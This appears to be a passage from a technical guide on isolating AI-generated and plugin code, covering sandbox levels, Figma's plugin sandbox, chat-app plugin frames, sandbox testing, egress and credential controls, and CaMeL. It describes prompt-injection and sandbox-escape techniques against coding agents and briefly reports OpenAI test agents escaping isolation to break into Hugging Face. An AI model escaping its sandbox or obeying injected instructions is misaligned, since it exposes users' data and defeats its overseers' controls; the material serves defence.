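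The module still runs inside the application's process, so a flaw in the WebAssembly runtime could expose everything that process can reach. Anthropic describes one such flaw, CVE-2026-2796, in which a browser's WebAssembly compiler produced incorrect machine code. Programs also run more slowly because the interpreter executes them step by step.

A browser frame, or iframe, displays one web page inside another. Browsers identify a page's origin by its protocol, domain and port, and stop pages from reading a page with a different origin. The frame's `sandbox` attribute also takes away abilities such as running scripts, submitting forms and opening windows, and the developer gives back only those the content needs. The two pages can then communicate only by sending messages. A flaw in the browser could expose the surrounding page or, combined with other flaws, the user's computer.

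Outside the browser, untrusted code usually runs as an operating-system process. The process gets files, memory and network connections from the kernel, the core of the operating system, through requests called system calls. By default, it can access anything that the user who started it can access.

Several tools limit what a running program can do. On Linux, seccomp lets a process install a filter that rejects chosen system calls, such as those that open network connections. Landlock lets a process give up access to files, and bubblewrap starts a program with a restricted view of the file system. OpenAI's Codex uses bubblewrap for files and seccomp for the network. macOS has a similar mechanism called Seatbelt. A program restricted this way starts almost as quickly as any other, but it still needs many system calls, and a flaw in how the kernel handles one of them could give an attacker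 control of the whole machine.

A container packages a program with its own files and gives it a separate view of the machine's processes and network. It shares the host's kernel, and its protection depends on its settings. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry survey in which 76% of Docker containers ran with elevated privileges. *Agent Code Sandbox Design*, a personal blog post, uses two published vulnerabilities to argue that default settings and container tools can let code escape.

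gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between a container and the host. It answers most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of its own, so an attacker usually has to break gVisor first and then the host. Programs that constantly open files or send data slow down because each request takes a longer route. Some software fails because gVisor doesn't support every system call.

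A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. If a program exploits a flaw in that kernel, it controls only the virtual machine. To reach the host, the program must also exploit a flaw in the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or the processor. Firecracker creates small virtual machines with few simulated devices, so there is less code to attack and less to start. The delivery company DoorDash runs coding agents in Firecracker machines, and 95% of them are ready in under five seconds, including the time to copy a project and install its build tools.

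| Level | Shared with the host | What a flaw could expose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter in WebAssembly | The application's process and the WebAssembly runtime | Everything the process can reach | Slower programs, fewer libraries |
| Browser frame | The browser | The surrounding page, possibly the computer | Messages and copies of data |
| Process under kernel rules | The kernel, except for blocked requests | The whole machine | Separate rules for each operating system |
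| Container | The kernel | The whole machine, including other containers | Careful configuration |
| Container with gVisor | A small part of the kernel's interface | The machine, usually after a second flaw | Slower file and network use |
| Small virtual machine | The hypervisor and the processor | The machine and other virtual machines | A second kernel to start and update |

### How Figma isolates its plugins

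Figma is a design tool that runs in the browser. Third parties write plugins for it in JavaScript, for example to check colour contrast or fill a design with data. Figma wanted plugins to be able to change a document without being able to take over the user's account or alter the editor itself. Figma's *How to build a plugin system on the web* describes three designs that its engineers considered.

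They spent about a month building the first, which ran each plugin in a frame with a null origin, one that matches no other page. The plugin received a copy of the document, changed it and sent the changes back. Each message and its reply took about 0.1 milliseconds, so a plugin that read one property from each of 100,000 shapes separately would have spent ten seconds waiting. Copying the document at the start avoided those messages, but copying one very large Microsoft file took 14 seconds, too long for a plugin that swaps two shapes.

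Changes to a document can also have side effects. Resizing one element may move everything inside it, and the code that handled this was in the editor, outside the frame. A plugin therefore had to send its change and fetch a new copy of the document before it could safely continue. Many plugin authors were designers with little programming experience, and testers struggled with the commands that make code wait.

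Figma dropped the design and ran plugins in the same thread as the editor, where they could change the document directly. It could no longer interrupt a plugin that hangs, but it accepted this because a plugin runs only when a user starts it, and the screen makes clear that a plugin is the cause of the hang.

The engineers then had two ways to keep plugins in the shared thread away from the editor's own objects. They compiled Duktape, a small JavaScript interpreter, to WebAssembly, and it passed nearly all the standard tests for the version of JavaScript it supports. But they preferred the Realms shim, a library from the company Agoric that ran plugin code on the browser's own JavaScript engine with a fresh set of built-in objects and hid the names of everything else. Plugins ran at full speed, and the browser's debugging tools worked.

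The Realms design was risky because the plugin's objects and the editor's objects were in the same engine. If Figma gave a plugin the editor's logging function, for example, the plugin could follow that function's references back to the editor. Checking every new function for such mistakes would have been too much work, so Figma wrote a small interface of about 500 lines and built all other plugin functions on top of it. The interface copies numbers and text between the two sides. For anything else inside the sandbox, the editor's code gets only a handle. It can use the handle to have the object read or changed, but it never holds the object itself, and the plugin never receives any of the editor's own objects.

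The finished design split each plugin into two parts that exchanged messages. One part ran in the Realms sandbox and could edit the document, but had no browser functions. The other ran in a null-origin frame and could show buttons and contact websites, but had no direct access to the document. A malicious plugin could still read the open document in one part and send it out through the other, so the split protected the editor and the user's account better than it protected the document's contents.

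The sandbox failed soon after the launch. On September 14, 2019, someone published a way to escape the Realms shim, and Agoric's private advisory two days later described more. In each case, the shim treated an object from one side of the sandbox as if it came from the other. Figma stopped approving new plugins on the first day, according to its *An update on plugin security* (2019). On September 18 it also blocked updates to existing plugins, because updates reached every open editor instantly. It found no evidence that any published plugin had exploited the flaws.

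Figma had fixed its copy of the shim but replaced it anyway. On September 25, nine days after starting work, it switched to QuickJS, another JavaScript interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. The change was quick because the 500-line interface worked with either sandbox. The two sides now represented objects so differently that the old kind of confusion could no longer happen. In October, *Realms and Evaluator Shim Security* (Warner, 2019) reported two further bugs and announced that the shim's makers were retiring it in favour of a smaller library.

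The switch made certain plugins somewhat slower. *Figma Plugins* describes map plugins that run slower than their developer thinks they should, though it adds that map data is unusually demanding. The switch also did not protect the functions that Figma offers to plugins. Positive Technologies' *Zero-click RCE in Figma Desktop* (2026) summarises research in which flaws in those functions and in the desktop program together allowed remote code execution.

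Figma reviews new plugins by hand to judge how they work for users. It doesn't rely on these reviews for security, because an audit can miss malicious code.

### Generated pages and plugin interfaces in chat products

Few pages in a chat need to edit a huge document in place, so chat products can use the frame that was too slow for Figma. Claude's Artifacts are small web applications that the model writes and the user can try immediately. According to Willison, they run in a frame with the `sandbox` attribute and a CSP, which restrict their access to browser storage and outside services.

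Plugins can supply interfaces too. The boiler firm's calendar plugin, for instance, could display a form with the free appointments. Salomon, Yosef and Chafik (2025), in *MCP Apps*, proposed a standard for this as an extension of MCP. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in January that ChatGPT, Claude, Goose and Visual Studio Code already supported it. In the boiler firm's case, it would work like this:

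1. The calendar's server declares an HTML template in advance and names the tool it belongs to.
2. The chat application can fetch and review the template before anyone uses the tool.
3. When the model calls the tool, the application loads the template in a sandboxed frame and passes it the free appointments as data.
4. When the clerk picks Thursday, the frame sends the application a structured message. The application can log the message and ask the clerk to confirm before it makes the booking.

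Salomon and colleagues considered letting servers return a complete interface with each result, which is easier for plugin authors. They postponed this partly because a fixed template is easier to review. As with any plugin, the server could change the template after the review, so the application should store a hash of the approved template and reject any that doesn't match.

The `sandbox` attribute is easy to misconfigure. Generated applications need `allow-scripts`, and developers often add `allow-same-origin` so that the page keeps its normal origin. A2UI, a project for interfaces that agents create, warns that a page with both permissions can access the page that contains it and remove its own `sandbox` attribute. The page can do so if the two share an origin. A2UI prevents this by putting the third-party application in an inner frame without `allow-same-origin`.

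assistant-ui, a library for building chat interfaces, grants both permissions but serves each plugin interface from a separate origin, computed from a hash of its content. The interface then keeps an origin of its own, which it needs for some browser features, and still can't reach the chat page. The drawback is that somebody has to run the extra domain. According to Nguyen, in *MCP App CSP Explained*, ChatGPT gives each application an address on a separate OpenAI domain, and Claude computes the address from the plugin server's URL. MCP-UI's *Using a Proxy Script for External URLs* forbids developers to host its intermediate page on the application's own origin, and its software checks for this mistake.

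OpenAI's *Security & Privacy*, the current guide for plugin developers, lists further limits in ChatGPT. Plugin interfaces can't use the clipboard or open the browser's own dialog boxes, which a user might mistake for messages from ChatGPT. They can embed frames only from origins the developer has listed. Embedding needs care because the embedded page is subject to its own CSP, not to the network limits on the interface around it.

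The frame confines only the visible part of a plugin. The plugin's server runs elsewhere, and OpenAI places no network restrictions on it. Information can also pass from the frame into the conversation. OpenAI's white paper on app security describes interfaces that pass "narrowly scoped UI state" to the model. An application should treat that state like any other untrusted text, since it could contain a prompt injection.

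Isolation also makes chat plugins slower to respond. OpenAI's *15 lessons learned building ChatGPT Apps* reports that tool calls often take several seconds, partly because of security sandboxing. It advises developers to send as much data as possible with the first response, so that later clicks don't need another call. Figma's frame relied on the same technique and failed because the documents were too large, but a week of appointments is much smaller.

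### When the sandbox does not start

A sandbox may be unavailable, for example because an administrator installed the application on a machine without bubblewrap, or ran it inside a container that lacks the kernel features bubblewrap needs. An application fails open if it then runs the code anyway, and fails closed if it refuses.

In *OpenAI4S*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source research agent of the same name that offers both. It was developed mainly at Peking University and published in September 2026. The model writes complete blocks of Python or R, which the system runs in long-lived sessions so that large datasets stay in memory. Where available, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux make files outside the project read-only and block direct network access.

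When it starts, OpenAI4S tests whether these limits work. In the default mode, called "auto", it reports a missing boundary and continues. In the enforcing mode, it refuses to start. Its other checks also behave differently when something goes wrong:

| Control in OpenAI4S | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, default mode | Limits files and network | Reports the problem and continues |
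| Sandbox, enforcing mode | Limits files and network | Refuses to start |
| Optional check of code by a language model | Refuses code that the model judges unsafe | Refuses if the model's answer is unreadable, but allows the code if no answer comes |
| Screening for biological and chemical risks | Stops code that the model rates "block" | Allows the code, with an advisory result if the answer is unreadable |

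The default has practical advantages. A scientist who tries the program on a laptop without bubblewrap gets a working tool and a warning, and a brief outage at a model provider doesn't stop a simulation that has been running for days. But the warning helps only if someone reads it and acts on it. Weeks later, colleagues who never saw it may be using the same installation and assuming that the sandbox is on.

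The failures can also coincide. One outage at the model provider would disable both model-based checks. If the sandbox had already failed to start, only a fixed list of suspicious patterns would remain, and by default that list allows code it can't classify. An attacker may also be able to cause a failure, because some inputs can make a checking service time out.

Not every control has to fail closed. If the sandbox has passed its test, running a program when the model check fails to return a result may be a reasonable risk, because the sandbox still limits the damage. The sandbox should fail closed wherever the program might come from an attacker. The boiler firm's assistant reads strangers' emails, so enforcing mode would be the right choice there. If the sandbox were unavailable, the clerk would have to add up twelve meter readings by hand.

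If a sandbox fails closed and nobody can explain why, an administrator may be tempted to switch it off for good, so the error message should name the missing component and explain how to install it. Testing the boundary at start-up, as OpenAI4S does, is better than reading a setting, because the setting can be on while the kernel enforces nothing. A long-running service should repeat the test, because a system update may change the result.

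### How researchers test sandboxes

A start-up test covers a few limits, and owners need to check many more. Rabin and colleagues built SandboxEval for researchers who run model-written code in order to grade it, often on a personal laptop. It consists of 51 small Python programs, each of which attempts something that untrusted code shouldn't be able to do:

- 19 try to learn about the machine, its folders and its files.
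- 17 try to list, change, run or take ownership of files.
- 8 try to contact the outside world, for instance by web request, email or cloud storage.
- 7 try something destructive, such as filling the disk, gaining administrator rights or shutting the machine down.

Rabin and colleagues wrote these tests by hand. They also asked three versions of Code Llama, Meta's coding model, for ten attempts at each test, but only 16% of the results were valid Python. Removing explanations mixed in with the code raised this to 40%, but most of those programs still couldn't run without changes, so they analyzed only the handwritten tests.

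The researchers also avoided doing real damage. Programs that only read information ran as written. For changes to files, the researchers only checked whether the program had permission to make them. For destructive tests, they used milder substitutes, such as writing random data to a folder to see whether a program could fill the disk.

Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems, runs untrusted code in containers under gVisor, as an ordinary user, with limits on time and resources and almost all network traffic blocked. When the test suite ran on Dyff, every attempt at outside contact or destructive action failed. Programs could write only to a folder for temporary files and one with information about running processes. On a research laptop, every attempt at outside contact succeeded, as did the attempts to restart or shut down the machine.

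The suite also found that programs could read the container's environment variables, which included keys and network addresses. Dyff's operators had to look into this. The container's strong isolation did not prevent it, because the platform itself had passed the values to the code.

SandboxEval records "denied" both when a program is refused permission and when it doesn't produce the expected result, so a test that fails because the container lacks a library looks like a successful defence. The laptop run partly guards against this, since it shows that the network tests work when nothing stops them. A team should run every test on an unprotected spare machine first, and count unexplained errors as unknown results.

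The suite also checks only how a sandbox is configured. None of its programs exploits a flaw in gVisor or the Linux kernel, so a well-configured plain container might score as well as a virtual machine. An owner needs other information to compare how strong the boundaries are.

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, published in March 2026, tries to provide it. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: the separation of the code from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over individual actions, and records of what happened. It rates each layer's strength from 0 to 4. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of Coder, a company that sells development environments, gives the fuller definitions:

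| Strength | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement |
| 1 | The code can ignore the limit, for example a setting that asks programs to use a certain network route |
| 2 | Software outside the code's control enforces the limit, but an operator could reconfigure it |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can lift it once it applies |
| 4 | The protected thing does not exist inside the sandbox |

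A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely an owner can adjust each limit. The first version rates 26 products. E2B, a cloud service that runs code in Firecracker virtual machines, gets 4 for separation from the host but only 1 for credentials, because the code can read any secrets stored in its environment. Claude Code gets 3 for separation from the host and 1 for credentials. The taxonomy calls the most common arrangement, a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, "a false sense of security".

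Under the taxonomy, a sandbox addresses data theft only if its file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. Of the four products whose scores appear as examples, only nono, a tool that applies kernel rules on the user's own machine, passes. The other three, including E2B and Claude Code, fail on credentials.

Because no product covers every layer well, the author recommends combining products and taking the higher score at each layer. Combining E2B with Warden, a tool that controls an agent's actions, raises the credentials score from 1 to 2, and the combination passes the test. This scoring assumes that both tools govern all of the code and that breaking one doesn't disable the other. Code that gains administrator rights in a virtual machine may be able to turn off a control tool running there.

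A TechRadar article scores part of the environment from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 before they broke into Hugging Face. It couldn't score the rest because the public accounts didn't describe the resource limits or the file boundary, and described the separation from the host only as "highly isolated". It rates the network layer at about 2, because all permitted traffic went through one proxy, a program that relays requests. That score would have met the taxonomy's minimum of 2 for data theft, but the layer failed because a previously unknown flaw in the proxy let the agents run code on it.

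He also argues that the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. That is plausible, but he couldn't score enough of the layers to show it, and his company sells environments for running agents. He is more convincing on what the taxonomy leaves out. It has no layer for what happens after an escape, such as an automatic shutdown or a step for replacing stolen passwords, and its ratings cover whether a system keeps records but not how quickly a person learns of a problem.

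Nearly all the published scores come from product documentation, not from tests, and the community has not yet reviewed the taxonomy. But the taxonomy includes a probe that owners can run inside their own sandbox. A buyer can use the scores to decide what to ask a vendor, then check the answers with the probe and tests like SandboxEval's.

### Choosing a level for the job

A boundary's overhead depends on what the code has to do, so the strongest boundary isn't always the one with the most overhead. Totalling twelve meter readings involves almost no data and no special libraries, so an interpreter in WebAssembly would start quickly and its slowness wouldn't matter. If the firm runs the interpreter in a process that kernel rules bar from files and the network, an attacker who breaks out of the interpreter still can't reach the customer database, and the extra layer adds almost no overhead.

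Charts and plugin forms belong in browser frames. Browser makers have spent years finding and fixing flaws in the boundary between a frame and the page around it, so the firm's main task is to set the frame's origin and `sandbox` permissions correctly. A frame is a poor choice only when the code needs constant access to a lot of data, as Figma's plugins did.

A coding agent on a developer's own computer is harder to confine because it needs the real project and build tools. Kernel rules suit it best. A container or virtual machine would share less with the computer, but it needs its own copy of the tools, and developers who find that inconvenient may switch the isolation off. Kernel rules are a poor choice, though, if the computer also holds customer records, because a single kernel flaw could expose them.

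If the boiler firm lets the assistant run pandas on a shared server, it should use gVisor or a small virtual machine. Analysing a spreadsheet is mostly arithmetic, so gVisor wouldn't slow it much. A job that opens thousands of small files might run faster in a virtual machine. Every option needs regular updates. A virtual machine has its own kernel and libraries to update, a container depends on updates to the host's kernel, and a WebAssembly interpreter needs updates both to itself and to the runtime around it. A small firm that can't keep up with these updates may do better to rent a sandbox service.

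A gas comparison takes seconds to rebuild, so the boiler firm can start a fresh sandbox for each email and delete it afterwards. If the firm kept sessions alive, as OpenAI4S does to avoid reloading a large dataset at every step, a program injected through one customer's email could leave altered data or functions behind for the next customer's calculation.

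## Controlling what leaves the sandbox: files, network, credentials and host calls

Deleting the sandbox after each email protects the next customer's calculation, but the program must first give the clerk a total, a chart and a booking. Larger jobs also need to write files, contact services and make host calls, which are requests to functions that run outside the sandbox on behalf of the code inside. An attacker who controls the program can use any of these channels without attacking the sandbox.

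*A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026), a post for the hosting company Vercel, gives the example of an agent that reads a project containing an injected instruction to upload private data. The agent doesn't need to escape its virtual machine, because an open network connection lets it send out anything it can read, even when the virtual machine works as designed. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached Hugging Face's systems from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

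### Files that programs outside the sandbox act on

A coding agent's sandbox usually lets the agent write only inside the project folder. That folder contains settings as well as source code, and some settings name a program to run. Editors, version-control tools and build systems read these settings automatically. If one of those tools runs outside the sandbox, a file the agent wrote can make it run code with the developer's full permissions.

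*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven findings in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, from several months of research at Pillar Security. In almost every case, the agent didn't have to break the sandbox.

| Product | Cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An extension outside the sandbox ran a Python interpreter that the agent could change | Fixed |
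| Cursor | Rules protected Git's settings by folder name, but Git can keep them under another name | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The editor ran commands from a settings file that the agent could write | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | The editor ran tasks from a settings file that the agent could write | Google lowered the rating |
| Antigravity | The sandbox's macOS rules permitted everything that their author had not listed | Google lowered the rating |
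| Codex | A list of safe commands checked each command's name but not its arguments | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could reach a powerful background service outside the sandbox | Fixed |

In the Python case, the agent got its code to run on the host by changing only files in its project folder. A Python project often contains its own copy of the interpreter, so that different projects can use different versions. Cursor's sandbox let the agent change that copy. Cursor's Python extension, which ran outside the sandbox, looked for interpreters in the project and started the one it found. This is a delayed form of the context gap, because the file takes effect only when another program opens it.

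Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but judged the flaws difficult to exploit. For one, it reasoned that an attacker would need to trick the developer or get them to trust a project containing an injected instruction. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google then moved on. Google's reasoning is weak for a tool whose users open other people's projects as part of their job. Pillar sells monitoring for developers' machines, so its prediction of "thousands more" such flaws deserves some caution, but the vendors' fixes confirm most of what it found.

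Cohen and colleagues recommend, where possible, running the tools that act on project settings under the same restrictions as the agent, so that the restrictions apply whichever file the tools read. This is more reliable than a list of files that the agent may not write. Cursor's rule for Git's settings was such a list, and it failed. Cohen and colleagues also recommend that a person approve any change an agent makes to a file that triggers automation, and that the product record whether the user, the original project or the agent created each file.

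The sandbox's own settings need the strictest controls. GitLab reads the sandbox configuration for its coding agents only from a project's default branch, the main version of the code. An agent can propose looser rules in its own copy, but they take effect only after somebody merges them into that branch.

A symbolic link is a file that points to another location, so a copying tool that follows one may read or write somewhere its user didn't expect. Release notes from Docker (2026) for Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in small virtual machines, describe several fixes for this kind of problem. Version 0.51.0 stopped links in shared folders from leading the copy command to other places on the host. In version 0.54.0, a sandbox refuses to start if the location of a saved shared folder now leads to a different folder. The general rule is to work out the final location at the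 moment of use and check that, because where a path leads can change after an earlier check.

The boiler firm can avoid most of this by not sharing a folder. The host gives the program the meter readings and accepts one JSON object in return, with a total for each winter and a list of monthly figures. The host checks that every value is a number in a plausible range and discards everything else. If the clerk wants a spreadsheet, the host builds it from those numbers, because a spreadsheet written by the program could contain formulas that the clerk's software would run.

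### Network addresses and the servers behind them

Adding up readings needs no network access, so the firm can block it entirely for that job. An agent that installs packages or queries a database does need access, so its owner has to decide which addresses it may contact. These limits are called egress control.

Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, the documentation for its sandbox service, describes three modes. The default allows any connection to the public internet, the strictest blocks all connections, including domain name (DNS) lookups, and the third allows only destinations the owner lists. The default therefore combines strong virtual machine isolation with an open network, a combination the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy criticised.

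A list of permitted domains doesn't always stop a program from reaching other sites. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it first sends the server's name unencrypted. Vercel's firewall checks that name against the list and passes the connection on without decrypting it. Many servers host several sites, and the request inside the connection can name a different site from the one the firewall checked. Vercel states that its firewall doesn't prevent this mismatch by default. This is a parsing gap, because the firewall and the server read the site's name from different parts of the message.

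Owners can close the gap by listing only narrow hostnames whose servers host nothing else, or by having the firewall decrypt traffic to a listed domain and write the approved name into each request. Decryption reduces privacy somewhat and takes extra processing, and Vercel decrypts traffic only to domains for which the owner has set up such rules.

In October 2026, AIR, the company that published Plugin4Shell, reported a different way through the same firewall. According to Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, the cause was how servers check digital certificates, the files that prove a machine's identity. While checking a certificate from the sandbox, an approved server could contact another address, and that request could carry data to an attacker. The sandbox communicated only with the approved server, so its firewall had nothing to block. In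 SearchLeak, similarly, a permitted Microsoft domain fetched an address that the attacker had chosen.

AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman told Smalley that Vercel had asked for time because it didn't yet know how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to her. Hoffman's team found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule it out. In principle, a firewall that ends the sandbox's encrypted connection and opens its own could pass on only the parts of a request that it can parse, which should leave no place for such a certificate. Until a fix exists, an owner can block the network altogether while the sandbox holds private data. AIR's demonstration sent data out but did not give the agent control of the host, although the headline of Smalley's article calls the flaw a path to escape.

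Two flaws in Docker Sandboxes left some traffic outside the network rules. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) reports that the allowlist applied to web requests but not to name lookups. A lookup sends the requested name, which can contain private text, to outside servers. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) lists versions from 0.13.0 as affected and 0.33.0 as fixed. OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) concerns ICMP, the protocol that network tools use to test whether a machine responds. Docker Sandboxes blocked ICMP when creating a network but didn't restore the block after its background service restarted. Rules for outgoing traffic therefore need to cover every protocol, and the host needs to reapply them whenever it rebuilds the network.

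Rules can also undermine each other. Vercel's firewall applies address-range and domain rules independently, so permitting a broad range cancels the effect of a careful domain list. If a policy permits ranges but lists no domains, name lookups are also unrestricted.

An owner can reduce the danger by changing the network rules during a job. Tuttle describes a workflow that starts with access to a package registry, loses that access before any untrusted code runs, briefly gets access to one destination to send the result, and ends with no connection. This resembles Schneider's rule that a program may not send anything after reading a file. If the private data arrives only after the firewall has closed, it can't leak through the earlier connection.

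### Keys that the code uses but never holds

Programs often have to prove to a service that they are allowed to use it, usually with an API key, a secret string that identifies an account. Anyone with the key can use it from any machine until the owner cancels it. A program that can read the key can therefore send a copy to someone outside the sandbox, who will still have it after the firm deletes the sandbox.

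Thieves can use a leaked key within a minute, which leaves hardly any time to notice the leak and cancel the key. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment by Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University, who published 300 software packages containing decoy keys on public registries. In the first batch of 100, bots first used the Amazon Web Services keys after a median of 51 seconds, and used 93% of them within five minutes. The decoys were in public view, so the experiment doesn't measure how often sandboxes expose keys. Some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had narrow permissions, and the bots used none of those to consume paid model time.

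The usual remedy is to keep the key on the host and have a proxy add it to outgoing requests, so the program in the sandbox never has it. Vercel's firewall does this for domains that the owner configures. It decrypts the request outside the virtual machine, inserts the key, and opens a new encrypted connection to the service.

The program can still do anything the key permits while it runs, such as deleting bookings. Vercel lets owners limit key insertion to certain paths and request types, but a request that matches no rule still goes to the service, only without the owner's key. That request could carry private data, and it could arrive under somebody else's account if the program supplied its own key. The owner needs a final rule that rejects every request the earlier rules didn't match.

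Docker Sandboxes also keeps keys outside the sandbox, but a flaw that came to light in November 2026 could cause it to send them to the wrong servers. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, by Peyton Kennedy, who found the flaw, concerns third-party agent kits, which are packaged configurations for coding agents. A developer approves a kit once. If the kit's author, or someone who had stolen the author's account, later changed the kit, the proxy could send the developer's real key to a server chosen by the attacker.

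The cause was an incomplete check of the developer's approval, which covers a kit, a service such as Anthropic or GitHub, and the addresses that may receive the key. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) explains that Docker recorded the approved addresses but, on later runs, checked only whether the developer had approved the service, without comparing those addresses with the kit's current ones. PCQuest lists 13 affected services, which shared the same code, and notes that the disclosure doesn't confirm widespread exploitation.

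Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0, released on November 30. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* that the proxy now enforces the approved addresses, with separate approvals for API keys and for OAuth, a login method that issues temporary keys. The proxy treats an approval without an address as no approval. Four weeks earlier, Docker had made a similar change for user-defined secrets, which stopped working unless the user named a destination.

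Cancelling every approval when a kit changes would also have stopped the attack, but developers would have to answer a new prompt at each update. Docker's fix prompts them again only when something relevant to the key has changed. This interrupts developers less often, but Docker's programmers have to identify correctly what is relevant.

The flaw was also hard to spot afterwards. Docker's log showed a permitted connection but not that the proxy had added a key to it. A useful log records each use of a secret, including the plugin, the destination and the time.

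Another Docker blog post, *Highlights from AWS re:Invent*, suggests that an agent should hold only the key for its model provider, and that the tools around it should hold all the others. With a proxy on the host, even the model provider's key can stay outside the sandbox.

### Narrow functions in place of general ones

The background service in Pillar's findings was Docker's, which starts and manages containers on a developer's computer. It runs outside the agent's sandbox with high privileges and accepts requests from programs on the same machine. In Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI, the sandbox prevented the agent from changing the host directly, but the agent could send requests to the service, which could make such changes for it. As with permitted objects in Python, the sandbox's safety depends on everything the code can reach through the service.

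GitLab's sandbox can leave such a path open because it always permits four destinations, two of which are names for the machine the agent runs on. An owner should find out which services are listening on that machine before relying on the domain list.

A safer host interface gives the sandboxed program capabilities that each allow one specific action. A function called `run_command(text)` can do anything the account running it can do, so its owner has to filter text again. A function called `free_slots(week)` can only return appointments for a week, whatever the program passes to it, as long as its author ensures that the argument is treated as data and not as code. In version 0.53.0 of Docker Sandboxes, for example, if a kit gives an installation step as a list of arguments, the program being run receives them literally, with no shell to interpret them.

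Approvals need the same precision and should apply to the exact thing the user saw. In version 0.51.0, a kit could ask to make one of its services reachable from the developer's computer, but each request needed the user's approval and lapsed after 45 seconds. A name alone doesn't reliably identify the sandbox a user has agreed to remove, because another sandbox might take over the name before the removal happens. In version 0.53.0, Docker changed the removal command so that it avoids deleting the other sandbox in that case.

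### A manifest for the calendar plugin

The boiler firm can write these rules in a manifest, a file that lists what a plugin may do. The plugin's code runs in a sandbox and can reach anything outside it only through the host, which enforces the manifest.

```
plugin calendar
  version     2.3, with the hash from the review
  sandbox     new for each email
  files       none
  secret      calendar_key, which stays on the host

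  function free_slots(week: date)
    request   GET calendar.example/v1/slots
    returns   up to 40 of {slot: id, start: time, end: time}
    approval  none

  function book_visit(slot: id from free_slots,
                      reason: service | repair | leak | other)
    customer  the host takes this from the open email
    request   POST calendar.example/v1/bookings
    returns   {booked: yes | no, reference: up to 12 digits}
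    approval  clerk, each time, lapses after 60 seconds

  other requests             refuse
  new code or new manifest   disable until review
```

Suppose the customer has asked for Thursday. The model calls `free_slots`, and the host checks that the argument is a date. The plugin's code prepares the request, the host's proxy adds the key, and the calendar returns a list of free slots. Nobody has to approve this step because it changes nothing. The model then calls `book_visit` with one of the slots. The host refuses any slot that wasn't in the list and itself fills in the customer's identity, so an instruction in the email can't make the model book a visit for somebody else.

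The application, not the plugin, then draws a confirmation box with the customer's name, the time and the reason. The clerk's click approves only those values, so the approval doesn't apply if the plugin tries to send a different time.

The manifest leaves out the note to the engineer that the model used to write, because 200 characters of free text can hold 18 phone numbers. With that note, an injected instruction could use one booking to send a page of the customer list to the calendar's publisher. With only 40 slots and four reasons to choose from, the arguments of one booking carry at most log₂(40 × 4), or about 7.3 bits. A phone number with ten unknown digits takes about 33 bits, so leaking one would take at least five bookings, and the clerk would have to approve each one. If the engineer needs to know about a dog in the garden, the clerk can type that into a box that the model can't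 fill in.

The calendar's response is also untrusted, so the host accepts only the listed fields. The reference must be 12 digits, so it cannot contain a sentence. If the publisher wants to show the clerk a message, the application can display it as plain text without giving it to the model.

A plugin's author will usually supply a manifest, but the firm should treat it as a request for permissions. The plugin should get only the permissions that appear in both the manifest and the firm's own policy. Docker fixed a violation of this rule in version 0.54.0. In its cloud service, a third-party kit's list of permitted addresses could replace the account's network policy unless the user had set one explicitly.

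A manifest also depends on a running sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, GitLab's agents run without it and the network rules don't apply, although the job's log contains a warning. Since version 19.6, administrators can make such jobs fail instead. GitLab says it can't guarantee this for projects that supply their own container image, because those projects also supply the sandbox program that GitLab looks for.

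### Fixing the plan before the model reads the email

The manifest limits each call but not what leads the model to make it. An email could still cause the model to offer the wrong slot, and a hurried clerk might approve it. A more ambitious approach is to choose the steps before any untrusted text can influence them.

Willison proposed a version of this in 2023, with two models. One can call tools but never reads untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but can't call tools. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues developed the idea into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The first model receives only the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program calls the second model to turn documents into typed values. A special interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its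 source and who may receive it.

If the clerk types "book this customer a visit on the day they ask for", the first model writes a program that fetches the email, has the second model extract a weekday, finds a slot on that day, and books it. The email can change the weekday but can't add a step, because the first model wrote the program before any model read the email.

The labels also protect a call's arguments. In Willison's simpler design, if the program sends a gas comparison to an address taken from the email, an attacker can't add a new step but can still choose the recipient. In CaMeL, a policy can require addresses for customer data to come from the firm's own records. The interpreter checks the label before the call and, if the address breaks the policy, either stops the program or asks the user.

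Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the benchmark on which AgentWarden made little difference. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an assistant without the defence, a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks that used to work. It also used nearly three times as many tokens in the median task. The drop in completed tasks is smaller than ShellPlan's, though the two systems did different work with different models.

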